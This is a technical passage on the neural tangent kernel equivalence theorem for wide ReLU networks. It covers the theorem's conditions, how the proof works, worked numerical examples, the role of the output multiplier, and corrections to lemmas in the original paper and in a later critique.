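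The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Two inputs that point in the same direction make λ0 zero at any depth, because their rows in H* are proportional. Opposite inputs make λ0 zero only in some cases. With one hidden layer, a single opposite pair gives a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so λ0 is 2, but the three opposite pairs formed by the six alternating points in the previous section give a zero eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues proved that their kernel, for networks with biases, is positive definite on the unit sphere for any non-polynomial activation function with bounded slope, so opposite inputs never give that kernel a zero eigenvalue.

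In practice λ0 is more likely to be very small than exactly zero. Two unit-length inputs 1° apart reduce it to about 0.006 in a network with one hidden layer. Each factor of 1/λ0 in the unknown polynomial then multiplies the required width by about 170. Adding training examples cannot raise λ0, so a larger dataset tends to increase the required width through both n and 1/λ0.

### Squared loss and unlimited training

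With squared loss and a fixed kernel, the outputs follow a linear differential equation whose end point is kernel regression. The link with kernels can hold for other losses too. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, argue that gradient descent on a very wide network matches training a model linear in the weights, whatever the loss. With a loss other than squared loss, however, the end point changes, and training may not converge to one.

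Under logistic loss, a common choice for classification, training on a single example with label 1 and kernel value K gives du/dt = K/(1 + exp(u)) for the output u. The right-hand side is always positive, so u grows without limit, roughly like log(Kt). The weights keep moving too, and at a finite width they may eventually leave the region where the kernel is nearly constant. Under squared loss, by contrast, the error shrinks exponentially when λ0 is positive, so the total distance the weights travel stays bounded however long training continues. This is why the theorem can allow unlimited time.

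The theorem requires infinite training time because the network equals kernel regression only once it has fitted the labels. Before then, some error remains in every component. With a fixed kernel and κ = 1, an error component with eigenvalue 2 falls to 1% of its initial size after 2.3 units of time, while one with eigenvalue 0.006 takes about 770. Stopping earlier therefore gives a different predictor, even if the network is very wide.

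The infinitesimal steps of gradient flow are mostly a convenience. With a fixed kernel matrix, an ordinary gradient step of size η multiplies an error component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. Gradient descent reaches the same end point if η is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. This limit is 0.86 in the two-point example with one hidden layer. Larger steps make the error grow, and the weights can then move far enough to change the kernel. For an actual network, a proof also has to show that the errors from finite steps don't accumulate, which Theorem 3.2 doesn't do.

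### Biases and the scaling of layers

Adding biases would change the kernel in the theorem, but an equivalence would still be possible, since Jacot and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both include biases. However, part of the 2019 proof relies on having no biases, because it uses the rule that scaling a layer's activity scales the output by the same factor.

The theorem can include first-layer biases. Appending a constant 1 to every unit-length input and dividing by √2 gives a new input of length 1, and the weights on the extra coordinate act as biases. For one hidden layer, the new kernel for two original inputs with inner product ρ equals the old kernel at (ρ + 1)/2. Opposite inputs become perpendicular, and no two different inputs remain parallel, so λ0 is positive for any training set without duplicates.

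The scaling of layers is much more important. Suppose a network with one hidden layer averaged its units, with a factor of 1/m where the theorem has √(2/m). Each weight's effect on the output would be of order 1/m. If all the weights shifted by an amount s in helpful directions, the output would change by only about s. Changing the output by 1 would require changes as large as the starting weights, and the tangent kernel would change too. Mean-field theories, which Lee and colleagues contrast with their own, use this scaling. It leads to feature learning, and the equivalence with a fixed kernel fails at any width.

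The conventional parameterisation uses small initial weights and no explicit factor in the layers. Lee and colleagues explain that it gives identical training if each weight matrix has its own learning rate with the right dependence on width. A single learning rate changes the kernel, because moving the factor √(2/m) into a weight matrix multiplies that matrix's term in the kernel by m/2. The first matrix in the theorem's network has no such factor, so its term becomes negligible next to the others as the width grows. With one hidden layer, only the outgoing weights' term remains, and training the whole network has the same limit as training only the last layer. In the two-point example, this would change the prediction at (−1, 0) from −0.189 to −0.467.

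### Lengths of inputs and sizes of labels

Liu and colleagues list the unit length of the test inputs among the theorem's assumptions and describe the inputs as lying on the surface of a sphere. For a network without biases this is only a convention. Multiply a test input x by a positive number c. Every unit in the first layer receives c times as much, ReLU passes the factor on, and the same happens in each later layer, so that

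f(θ, cx) = c f(θ, x)

for any weights θ, including those at the end of training. By the closed forms above, the kernel prediction grows by the same factor. If the two predictions differ by at most ε at x, they differ by at most cε at cx. The theorem therefore covers test inputs of every length, with a tolerance proportional to the length. In a network with biases the output no longer scales in this way, and a result for unit-length inputs would not extend so easily.

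The theorem places no condition on the lengths of the *training* inputs, but its proof needs one. Theorem 3.1 assumes lengths of at most 1, and two steps in its proof use lengths close to 1. The proof also assumes that the vector of initial errors on the n training examples has length at most on the order of √n. Since the initial outputs are near zero, the labels must have a typical size of around 1 or less.

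These two requirements are connected. If training input xᵢ has length rᵢ, kernel regression makes the same predictions as it would for the unit-length input xᵢ/rᵢ with label yᵢ/rᵢ. The lengths cancel from the kernel matrix and only divide the labels. A training input of length 0.01 with label 1 therefore has the same effect as a unit-length input with label 100.

The theorem needs some limit on the size of the labels. Doubling all the labels exactly doubles the kernel prediction, but it also roughly doubles how far the network's weights must move. At a fixed width, large enough labels will push the weights out of the region where the kernel stays constant. For example, recording a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes the labels a thousand times larger and so requires a wider network, but the width condition has no term for label size. The theorem is therefore best read with the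 added conditions that the training inputs have length about 1 and the labels are of moderate size.

### Comparison with the 2018 and 2019 limit theorems

The earlier results by Jacot and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues are asymptotic. They apply as the width goes to infinity and give no guarantee for a network of a given size.

| | Jacot and colleagues (2018) | Lee and colleagues (2019) | Arora and colleagues (2019) |
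|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives | Not restricted to ReLU | ReLU |
| Widths | Go to infinity one layer after another | Narrowest layer goes to infinity | Finite and equal |
| Training time | Finite | Finite | Unlimited |
| Biases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | The tangent kernel converges to a fixed kernel throughout training | The outputs approach those of a linearised network | The final prediction is within ε of kernel regression |

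Taking the widths to infinity one at a time simplifies the proof, because each layer has reached its limit before the next one grows. But no actual network has an infinitely wide first layer and a finite second one. Jacot and colleagues expected their result to hold when all the widths grow together as well.

The more important difference is how much of training the theorems cover. An asymptotic theorem for a fixed time T guarantees that a wide enough network stays close to the kernel's path until T. But the required width could increase with T, so every finite network might eventually drift away from the kernel prediction. Jacot and colleagues give a formula for the end of training, but they derive it by taking the width to infinity before the time. Arora and colleagues fix a finite width and prove one error bound that holds at all times, so their result applies to a finite network at the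 end of training.

Lee and colleagues compare the network with its own linearisation, a model whose gradient stays fixed at its value for the random starting weights. This model uses that network's empirical tangent kernel and keeps its random initial outputs, so it needs no output multiplier. For squared loss, they show that the two models' outputs on the training data differ by at most a constant times 1/√width. They describe similar bounds for test points, with constants that can depend on the training time. In their simulations, the change in the kernel shrank faster, at a rate closer to 1/width. They also derive the mean and variance of the infinitely wide network's predictions across random starts at every time during training. The 2019 equivalence theorem has no counterpart because it makes the effect of the random initial outputs negligible.

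Arora and colleagues say they are, to their knowledge, the first to prove rigorously that a fully trained network is equivalent to a kernel predictor. Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers counted the non-asymptotic analysis among the paper's contributions, while the fourth judged the paper technically sound but had not verified the proofs. One reviewer asked whether convolutional networks approach their kernels' performance as the number of channels grows. Arora and colleagues remark in the conference version that the proof can be generalised to convolutional and residual networks, but Theorem 3.2 covers only fully connected ones.

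## How the proof works

If a finite network's tangent kernel stayed equal to its infinite-width limit, the theorem would follow directly from the formula for the end of training. But the kernel starts slightly different from that limit and changes during training, so the proof has to bound both errors and their effect on the prediction. Theorem 3.1 of Arora et al. shows that the kernel starts close to its limit. Lemma F.2 shows that it stays close however long training continues, and Lemma F.1 shows that small kernel errors cause only a small error in the prediction.

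### The kernel before training

Each weight matrix contributes a term to the tangent kernel, equal to a forward factor g(x)·g(x′) times a backward factor b(x)·b(x′). The vector g lists the activations of a layer, and b lists how strongly the network's output responds to each unit.

The forward factor is the easier one because every layer applies new random weights. Once the activities of one layer are fixed, the units of the next layer are independent, so the inner product g⁽ʰ⁾(x)·g⁽ʰ⁾(x′) is an average over m independent terms and typically lies within about 1/√m of its expected value. Errors from lower layers add up, but ReLU layers do not amplify them. Arora and colleagues take the precise bound from a 2016 paper by Daniely, Frostig and Singer, which gives a width of order (L²/ε²) log(L/δ) as enough to keep every forward factor within ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

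The backward factor is harder because W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ and b⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ are not independent. b⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ depends on which units of layer h + 1 are active, and W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ helps determine this in the forward pass. The weight vector into each active unit has a positive inner product with g⁽ʰ⁾, so these weights are not a representative sample of all the weights.

Lemma E.3 handles the dependence between W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ and b⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ by showing that the forward pass uses only a small part of the matrix. For two inputs, the forward pass depends on W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ only through the products W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾g⁽ʰ⁾(x) and W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾g⁽ʰ⁾(x′). Each row of the matrix is a standard normal vector in m dimensions, and these products fix its components in the plane of g⁽ʰ⁾(x) and g⁽ʰ⁾(x′). A standard normal vector has independent components in perpendicular directions, so the forward pass gives no information about the row's components in the other m − 2 dimensions.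 In those dimensions, the proof can replace W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ with a fresh Gaussian copy that is independent of b⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾. Claim E.2 then shows that the contribution of these dimensions to b⁽ʰ⁾(x)·b⁽ʰ⁾(x′) is within about 1/√m of the value that the kernel recursion requires.

The two remaining dimensions could still spoil the result, and this is where the proof uses ReLU's scaling property. The vector (W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾)ᵀb⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ is the derivative of the output with respect to g⁽ʰ⁾. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying g⁽ʰ⁾ by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

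g⁽ʰ⁾ · (W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾)ᵀb⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ = f(θ, x).

The component of the vector along g⁽ʰ⁾(x) is therefore the network's output divided by the length of g⁽ʰ⁾(x). Before training, the output and the length of g⁽ʰ⁾(x) are both of order one, so the component is too, whereas the whole vector has a length of about √m. At a width of m = 10,000, the component is about a hundredth of the total length. Without the scaling property this identity fails, and the simplest bound on the component is of order √m, which is useless because the whole vector's length is of the same order.

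The other direction in the plane is the part of g⁽ʰ⁾(x′) perpendicular to g⁽ʰ⁾(x). Since b⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾(x) depends only on the forward pass at x, the weights in this direction are still random relative to b⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾(x) and cause no difficulty. Claim E.3 combines the bounds for the two directions.

These steps also explain the exponents in the width condition of Theorem 3.1, (L⁶/ε⁴) log(L/δ). The backward factor uses Σ̇, whose slope becomes infinite as ρ approaches 1. An error of 0.0002 in ρ, from 1 to 0.9998, changes Σ̇ by 0.0064. To guarantee an error of at most ε in Σ̇, the forward factors must be accurate to about ε², which raises the required width from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε⁴. The backward errors accumulate over the layers to as much as 3Lε, so each layer needs an accuracy of ε/(3L). Substituting this for ε in L²/ε⁴ gives L⁶/ε⁴ up to a constant. The forward factors need the stricter ε² accuracy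 only when the inputs are nearly parallel. For inputs 60° apart, the slope of Σ̇ in the first layer is 0.37.

Theorem 3.1 covers one pair of inputs, but the prediction at x involves every pair among the n training inputs and x. With 1,000 training inputs, there are 501,501 pairs, counting each input paired with itself. A union bound over all these pairs increases the required width only through its logarithmic factor.

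### Small weight changes, large output changes

Weight changes of about 1/√m can change the output by a finite amount while barely changing the kernel, because the output and the kernel depend differently on the width m.

Take the network with one hidden layer, f(x) = √(2/m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x), and raise every outgoing weight aᵣ by 1/√m. For an input of length 1, the output changes by

√(2/m) × (1/√m) × Σᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x) = √2 × (average of max(0, wᵣ·x)) ≈ √2 × 0.40 = 0.56.

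The width m cancels out of the change in the output. When m increases from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the rise in each outgoing weight shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001, but the output still rises by 0.56.

The part of the tangent kernel that contains the outgoing weights is (2/m) Σᵣ aᵣ² (x·x′) 1ᵣ(x, x′). Changing aᵣ by 1/√m changes aᵣ² by about 2aᵣ/√m. Even if every change increased aᵣ², the kernel value at x = x′ would rise by only about 1.6/√m. At a width of 10,000, this is 0.016, compared with a total kernel value of 2.

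The output is 1/√m times a sum of m terms of mixed sign, which mostly cancel before training. If training shifts every term slightly in the same direction, the shifts add up and can change the output a lot. The kernel at x = x′ is 1/m times a sum of m positive terms. It is therefore an average, and a small change in every term changes it only slightly.

The direction of the weight changes matters as well as their size. Gradient descent moves the outgoing weights in directions whose effects on the output add up. If these weights moved by 1/√m with random signs, the effects would mostly cancel, and the output would typically change by only 1/√m, or 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

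Individual weights between two hidden layers change even less. The matrix has m² weights, and the output's derivative with respect to each is of order 1/m. If each weight moves by about 1/m in the helpful direction, the output changes by about m² × (1/m) × (1/m) = 1. At a width of 10,000, the matrix has 100 million weights of typical size 1, and each moves by about 0.0001. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song 2018) makes the same point about its own limit on weight movement, which "seems small, but is in fact quite large" because a change within the limit can alter the outputs completely and fit the training data.

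### Why the weights stay close to their starting values

The calculation above shows that small changes are enough to fit the labels. The proof also has to show that gradient flow makes no larger ones, even in unlimited time. The argument is easiest to follow in the setting of Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, who considered one hidden layer, fixed the outgoing weights at random values of 1 or −1 and trained only the incoming weights. With their scaling factor of 1/√m, the kernel matrix has the entries

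Hᵢⱼ(t) = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (fraction of units active on both xᵢ and xⱼ),

so it can change only when a unit switches on or off for some training input. In this subsection λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width limit of this matrix. Three facts then support each other.

*Small movements keep the kernel stable.* If the weight vector wᵣ moves by at most R, unit r can change between active and inactive for a unit-length input x only if wᵣ·x was between −R and R at the start. The initial value of wᵣ·x is a standard normal variable, so the probability of this is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. With R = 0.01, the expected fraction of units that change for any given input is below 1%.

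*A stable kernel makes the error decay.* If the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ0/2, then

d‖u − y‖²/dt = −2(u − y)ᵀH(t)(u − y) ≤ −λ0‖u − y‖²,

and the squared training error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ0t).

The weight vectors move little because the error decays quickly. Each one's speed is at most √(n/m) ‖u − y‖. Since the error decays exponentially, even over infinite time each vector travels a total distance of at most order √n ‖u(0) − y‖/(λ0√m), which shrinks as the network gets wider.

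Each fact assumes the one before it, and the first assumes the third, so the proof uses continuity in time to avoid circularity. Let R be a radius small enough that the kernel is stable while every weight vector remains within R of its start. Then let the width be large enough that R′, the total distance in the third fact, is less than R. Suppose some weight vector reaches distance R, and let t₀ be the first time this happens. Until t₀, every weight vector is within R of its start, so the kernel is stable. The error therefore decays, which means no weight vector has moved further than R′. But R′ is less than R, which contradicts the choice of t₀. So no weight vector ever reaches distance R, and all three facts hold at all times.

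In Du and colleagues' proof, the requirement R′ < R leads to a width of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³). With 100 training examples, λ0 = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the width is 10¹⁹ hidden units times an unspecified constant. They used only the simplest probability bounds and expected sharper ones to reduce the required width. They also trained networks of this kind on 1,000 random points on a sphere with random labels. In wider networks, fewer units switched and the largest weight movement was smaller, in line with the proof.

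Du and colleagues also extended the result to gradient descent with finite steps. An induction over the steps replaces the argument about the first time t₀. With a step size η of order λ0/n², each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ0/2. Strictly speaking, gradient flow on a ReLU network isn't an ordinary differential equation because ReLU has no derivative at zero, as they point out in a footnote.

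### The same argument in a deep network

In a network with L hidden layers, the weights of one layer affect the gradients of all the others, so Arora and colleagues run the argument for all L + 1 weight matrices together. Lemma F.7 shows that a matrix moves little if the error decays and the other matrices stay close to their starting values. Lemma F.8 shows that the error decays if all the matrices stay close. They prove in Lemma F.9 that both properties hold by considering the first time either one fails and deriving a contradiction, as in the case of one hidden layer.

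Arora et al. credit the general plan to *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and to the January 2019 paper on two-layer networks. The estimates for deep ReLU networks come from Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who say that *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima* covers only smooth activation functions and that its bounds for fully connected networks grow exponentially with depth.

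Lemma F.3 shows that if each gradient changes by at most ε, the kernel changes by at most a constant times ε, because the kernel is an inner product of two gradients of moderate length. The gradient for one weight matrix is b gᵀ, so it's enough to bound the changes in the forward vector g and the backward vector b.

Suppose every weight matrix changes by at most ω√m in spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A random m by m matrix initially has spectral norm about 2√m, so ω is roughly the relative change. Lemma F.4 then bounds the change in the forward vectors by order ω, and Lemma F.5 bounds the change in the backward vectors by order ω^(1/3). Both bounds also contain powers of L and a factor of √(log m).

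Proving a moderate dependence on depth was difficult because a single random ReLU layer can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2, and multiplying this worst case over 20 layers would give a factor of a million. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a network with L layers, a product of many layers stretches any vector by at most order √L, because no vector is stretched by the worst-case factor at every layer.

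The cube root comes from units that switch on or off. The trained weights depend on the initial ones in a complicated way, so the proof covers every possible change of relative size ω. The most harmful change switches the units whose inputs are closest to zero. About a fraction τ of the m units have inputs smaller than τ in size, and pushing all of them across zero takes a change with a squared length of about mτ × τ² = mτ³. A change of relative size ω has a squared length of about mω², so τ can be as large as about ω^(2/3). Switching this fraction of the units changes the backward vector by about the square root of the fraction, which is ω^(1/3). If ω = 0.001, the most harmful change switches about 1% of the units and alters the backward vector by about 10%, ignoring constants and the effect of depth.

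Lemma F.7 gives a bound of order √n/λ0 on the distance a weight matrix moves during training. The calculation omits the output multiplier κ and some factors of n, and including them gives a bound of order n/(κλ0). A smaller κ therefore makes the weights move further, because the unscaled output must change more to fit the same labels. Neither bound grows with the width, but the permitted distance ω√m does, so a wide enough network never reaches that limit.

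This gives Lemma F.2, which states that the empirical tangent kernel stays within a chosen tolerance of its initial value at all times, for every pair drawn from the training inputs and the test input. The same argument covers the test input because the estimates hold for any fixed input.

The argument is less complete where it borrows bounds from Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who trained only the matrices between hidden layers and froze the first and last. Arora and colleagues train every matrix. They remark that the bounds still hold, as one can see by "scrutinizing their proof", but they don't write out the extended version. The extension is plausible, since the first and last matrices each add just one more small change to the same chain of products.

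Allen-Zhu and colleagues had also shown, in their Theorem 5, that the kernel stays close to its random starting value for every weight change below a certain size, at a width polynomial in the depth. They stated this as a separate theorem only in a later version of their paper, after some readers had missed it in the proofs. The 2019 equivalence theorem adds the comparison with the deterministic kernel Θ and carries it through to the final prediction.

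### From kernel errors to the prediction

Lemma F.1 compares two training processes over time. One is the gradient flow of the network. The other is gradient flow on a linear model whose features give the kernel Θ exactly and whose output starts at zero, which ends at the kernel regression prediction. Let u_nn(t) and u_ntk(t) be their outputs on the training data, and let k_t(x) be the list of empirical kernel values between x and the training inputs at time t. With the output multiplier κ, the two predictions at x change at the rates

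−κ² k_t(x)ᵀ(u_nn − y) and −κ² k(x)ᵀ(u_ntk − y).

Integrating the difference over all of training gives the final gap:

f_nn(x) − f_ntk(x) = f₀(x) − κ² ∫ [k_t(x)ᵀ(u_nn − y) − k(x)ᵀ(u_ntk − y)] dt,

where f₀(x) is the network's output before training, including the multiplier. Adding and subtracting k(x)ᵀ(u_nn − y) splits the expression in square brackets into

(k_t(x) − k(x))ᵀ(u_nn − y) + k(x)ᵀ(u_nn − u_ntk).

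The first part comes directly from wrong kernel values at the test input. The second comes indirectly from wrong kernel values among the training inputs, which make the network fit the labels along a slightly different path.

Let ε_init bound the outputs before training, ε_test the length of k_t(x) − k(x), and ε_H the spectral norm of H(t) − H*, with ε_H at most λ0/2. Arora and colleagues then state the bound

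|f_nn(x) − f_ntk(x)| ≤ O( ε_init + (√n/λ0) ε_test + (√n/λ0²) log(n/(ε_H λ0 κ)) ε_H ).

The proof uses a small multiplier, κ, to control ε_init. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020) criticise this choice in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* and set κ = 1 instead.

The term with ε_test comes from multiplying the kernel error by the training error integrated over time. The training error starts at order √n and decays at a rate of at least κ²λ0/2, so its integral is of order √n/(κ²λ0). The factor κ² in front of the integral cancels the one in the denominator, so a small multiplier κ slows training but does not increase this term.

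The gap between u_nn and u_ntk starts near zero and grows at a rate of at most κ²ε_H times the training error. Arora and colleagues use this to bound the gap by a constant times κ²√n ε_H t. To bound the term with ε_H, they must integrate the gap over time, and integrating this bound over all time would give infinity. They therefore use it only up to a time t₀ of order log(n/(ε_H λ0 κ))/(κ²λ0). After t₀, both models have nearly fitted the labels, so the rest of the integral is negligible.

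The printed bound contains two errors. Integrating a quantity proportional to t up to t₀ gives a result proportional to t₀², so the logarithm should be squared. The last term should also contain the length of k(x), which can be as large as (L + 1)√n. Neither error affects the theorem, because its width condition allows any polynomial.

A later proof avoids the logarithm altogether. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (2023) shows that the gap between the two sets of training outputs itself decays exponentially. In the notation used here, with κ = 1 and both models starting from zero output,

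‖u_nn(t) − u_ntk(t)‖ ≤ ‖y‖ ε_H t exp(−(λ0 − ε_H)t).

The gap between the two models' predictions on the training data first grows and then shrinks to zero, because both models converge to the same labels. Its integral over infinite time is at most ‖y‖ ε_H/(λ0 − ε_H)², so there is no need to split the integral at t₀.

In the two-point example, λ0 is 1.682, the label vector has length 1.414, k(x) has length 1.859 and the kernel prediction is 0.393. Suppose that κ = 1, the network's initial output is zero, and every kernel value stays within 0.01 of its limit throughout training. Then ε_test is at most 0.014 and ε_H at most 0.02. The direct effect is at most 0.014 × 1.414/1.662 = 0.012, and the indirect effect is at most 1.859 × 1.414 × 0.02/1.662² = 0.019. The trained network's prediction is therefore within about 0.031 of 0.393. The bound is fairly tight here, since constant kernel errors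 of 0.01 with the least favourable signs would shift the prediction by 0.021.

The estimates for deep networks are far more wasteful. To bring the last term of Lemma F.1 below ε, with the missing factor restored, each kernel value must be accurate to about ελ0²/n². The kernel can change by ω^(1/3), so ω must be below about ε³λ0⁶/n⁶. The weights travel up to n/(κλ0), which must be less than ω√m. Together these requirements give a width of order

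m ≈ n¹⁴/(κ²λ0¹⁴ε⁶),

even without the factors for depth and the logarithms. With 100 training examples this is 10²⁸ units per layer before λ0, κ and ε increase it further.

Much of this comes from the cube root. The distance travelled does not depend on the width, so ω falls like 1/√m and the bound on the kernel's change falls only like m^(−1/6). Halving the bound therefore takes a network 64 times as wide, whereas in the simulations of Lee and colleagues, doubling the width roughly halved the change itself. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for practical use. They attribute most of the excess to worst-case analysis of the kink in ReLU and say that smooth activation functions would allow much better bounds.

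## Random starting outputs, the small multiplier and the ridge penalty

As a network gets wider, its tangent kernel converges to fixed values, but its outputs before training stay random. With standard normal weights and κ = 1, the starting output f₀(x) at a unit-length input is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1 at any large width. So two wide networks with different starting weights start as different functions, and training removes only part of the difference.

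### The random remainder

The first section derived the trained network's prediction in the infinite-width limit. With κ = 1 it is

f∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹f₀(X)],

where f₀(X) is the vector of starting outputs on the training inputs. The trained function is the starting function plus kernel regression on y − f₀(X), the errors that the starting function makes on the labels. The bracket is the random remainder. It is zero at the training inputs, where the network has to match the labels, but generally not elsewhere.

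Lee and colleagues derived the spread of the predictions at every time during training. At the end of training, their formula reduces to the variance of the bracket. Let Σ be the Gaussian process kernel, which is the covariance of the starting outputs, and let q = (H*)⁻¹k(x). Then

variance = Σ(x, x) − 2qᵀΣ(X, x) + qᵀΣ(X, X)q.

In the two-point example with one hidden layer, q = (0.745, 0.353). The three terms of the variance give 1 − 1.742 + 0.847 = 0.105, so the standard deviation is 0.32. The kernel prediction is 0.393, but 95% of infinitely wide networks end up between −0.24 and 1.03, and about 11% predict a negative number. On the far side of the circle, at (−1, 0), the standard deviation is 0.96 and the kernel prediction is only −0.189, so the starting function matters more there than the training data.

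The remainder averages to zero over random starts, which is why Jacot and colleagues could describe the *average* prediction of infinitely wide networks as kernel regression. Averaging many trained networks would therefore recover the kernel prediction, but it takes 400 networks to reduce the standard deviation in the example from 0.32 to 0.016.

If training changes only the last layer, Σ replaces the tangent kernel, and the variance becomes Σ(x, x) − Σ(x, X)Σ(X, X)⁻¹Σ(X, x). This is the variance of a Gaussian process's prediction conditioned on noise-free labels, so each trained network is a random sample from the Bayesian posterior. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.322, very close to the value for full training. Lee and colleagues point out that this Bayesian interpretation does not apply to networks in which every layer trains.

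### What the multiplier changes

Multiplying the network's output by κ multiplies the starting outputs by κ and the tangent kernel by κ². The κ² cancels between k(x) and (H*)⁻¹, so the kernel prediction stays the same while the remainder is multiplied by κ. Arora and colleagues used κ = 0.05 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. In the two-point example, this value reduces the standard deviation to 0.016, and 95% of networks predict between 0.361 and 0.424. Keeping 95% of networks within 0.01 of the kernel prediction would require a κ of about 0.016, even at infinite width.

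A smaller κ also slows training by a factor of 1/κ², or 400 for κ = 0.05. Ordinary gradient descent can largely offset this with larger steps, because the largest stable step size grows by the same factor.

The greater cost is that the weights have to move further. To fit the labels from zero output, the vector of all the weights must move a distance of √(yᵀ(H*)⁻¹y)/κ in the wide limit. In the example this is 1.09 for κ = 1 and 21.8 for κ = 0.05. The starting weight vector has 3m entries of typical size 1, so its length is about √(3m):

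| Width m | Length of starting weights | Relative movement, κ = 1 | Relative movement, κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 55 | 2.0% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 173 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,732 | 0.06% | 1.3% |

At a width of 1,024, the small multiplier nearly removes the random remainder but makes lazy training doubtful. The CIFAR-10 networks also had 1,024 channels, but they were convolutional and much deeper, so these percentages do not apply to them directly. If κ shrank as fast as 1/√(2m), the factor √(2/m) in front of the hidden units would become 1/m. This is the averaging scaling described earlier, and under it the equivalence fails at any width. The theorem avoids this by requiring a width polynomial in 1/κ.

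### A missing term in Lemma F.1

Lemma F.1 bounds the prediction error caused by errors in the kernel. Its proof compares the network with a kernel model whose outputs start at zero. At time zero, their outputs on the training data therefore differ by the network's starting outputs, a vector of length at most √n ε_init. Arora and colleagues include this term in one line of the proof but omit it from the next bound.

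The omission matters because the proof's bounding method is too crude for this term. Integrating the term up to the cutoff time t₀ gives an error of order (n/λ0) ε_init, times a logarithm and a factor for depth. To keep that error small, κ would have to shrink in proportion to λ0/n, which is 1/100,000 with 1,000 examples and λ0 = 0.01. In the theorem, κ depends on n only through a logarithm and doesn't depend on λ0.

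A short calculation that is not in the paper closes the gap. With a fixed kernel, the missing term contributes exactly κqᵀf₀(X) to the difference between the predictions, where f₀ is the starting output before multiplication by κ. This is the second part of the remainder. Its variance is κ²qᵀΣ(X, X)q. The kernel matrix H* is a sum of L + 1 positive semidefinite matrices, one for each weight matrix, and Σ(X, X) is one of them. Replacing Σ(X, X) with H* therefore cannot lower the value:

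qᵀΣ(X, X)q ≤ qᵀH*q = k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹k(x) ≤ Θ(x, x) = L + 1.

The last inequality holds because k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹k(x) is the squared length of the part of φ(x) that lies in the span of the training features, which cannot be longer than φ(x) itself. So in the infinite-width limit, the missing term has a standard deviation of at most κ√(L + 1), no matter how many training examples there are or how small λ0 is. At finite width, errors in the kernel add further terms, but a large enough polynomial width makes them negligible.

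The same argument applies to the whole remainder. Its standard deviation is at most κ times the distance from φ(x) to the span of the training features, which is √(Θ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹k(x)). In the example with κ = 1, this bound is 0.69 and the actual standard deviation is 0.32. The theorem's condition on κ therefore remains valid for networks of a given depth. However, this argument adds a factor of √(L + 1) to 1/κ, and the printed condition on κ does not involve depth.

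### The objection that the trained output vanishes

Kim and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which applies when the tolerance ε is meant to shrink as the number of training examples n grows, for instance like a power of 1/n. The theorem then requires κ to shrink too, and they argue that the trained network's output goes to zero and can no longer fit the labels.

Kim and colleagues start from Lemma F.7, in which Arora and colleagues state that training moves each weight matrix by at most order √n/λ0. The output is κ times the product of the last row of weights and the last hidden layer, which has a length of order one, so the trained output is at most of order κ√n/λ0. If κ shrinks faster than λ0/√n, this bound tends to zero while the labels stay the same size. The network then cannot fit the labels, which contradicts Lemma F.9, under which the training error decays to zero. To show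 that this case is realistic, Kim and colleagues computed λ0 for random samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it does not grow with n.

The width condition in their appendix is polynomial in 1/κ, as in the original theorem, so the width must grow as κ shrinks.

The mistake is in the bound from Lemma F.7, whose printed proof drops a factor of 1/κ² from one line to the next. The gradient of the scaled network contains a factor κ, but the training error takes a time of order 1/(κ²λ0) to decay. Together these give the corrected bound from the previous section, n/(κλ0), which grows as κ shrinks. Multiplying it by κ gives a bound of n/λ0 on the output, which doesn't depend on κ, so the contradiction no longer arises.

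The two-point example shows the same cancellation. The weights move a distance of 1.09/κ and the output's response to that movement is proportional to κ, so the prediction in the wide limit is 0.393 for every κ. Kim and colleagues found an inconsistency between two printed lemmas, but correcting the first lemma resolves it, and the theorem still holds. Their objection would not apply for a fixed tolerance even if the bound were right, because with a fixed tolerance κ shrinks only logarithmically in n, much more slowly than λ0/√n.

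They make a similar objection to the January 2019 paper on two-layer networks. There, κ is the initial standard deviation of the incoming weights, and the outgoing weights aᵣ are fixed random signs. The paper's Lemma A.4 bounds the trained output by averaging over these signs as if the trained incoming weights were independent of them. But the gradient for wᵣ contains aᵣ, so the signs determine which way each weight vector moves.

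Suppose that there is one training input with label 1 and that κ is tiny, so the output starts near zero. To fit the label, each active unit's weight vector moves by about 2aᵣ/√m in the direction of the input. The output then changes by

(1/√m) × (m/2 active units) × aᵣ² × 2/√m = 1,

because every aᵣ² is 1. If the movements were independent of the signs, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the output would typically change by only 0.014 at a width of 10,000. Lemma A.4 assumes this cancellation, although the actual movements follow the signs and add up. The conclusion that a small κ prevents the network from fitting its labels therefore fails for two-layer networks as well.

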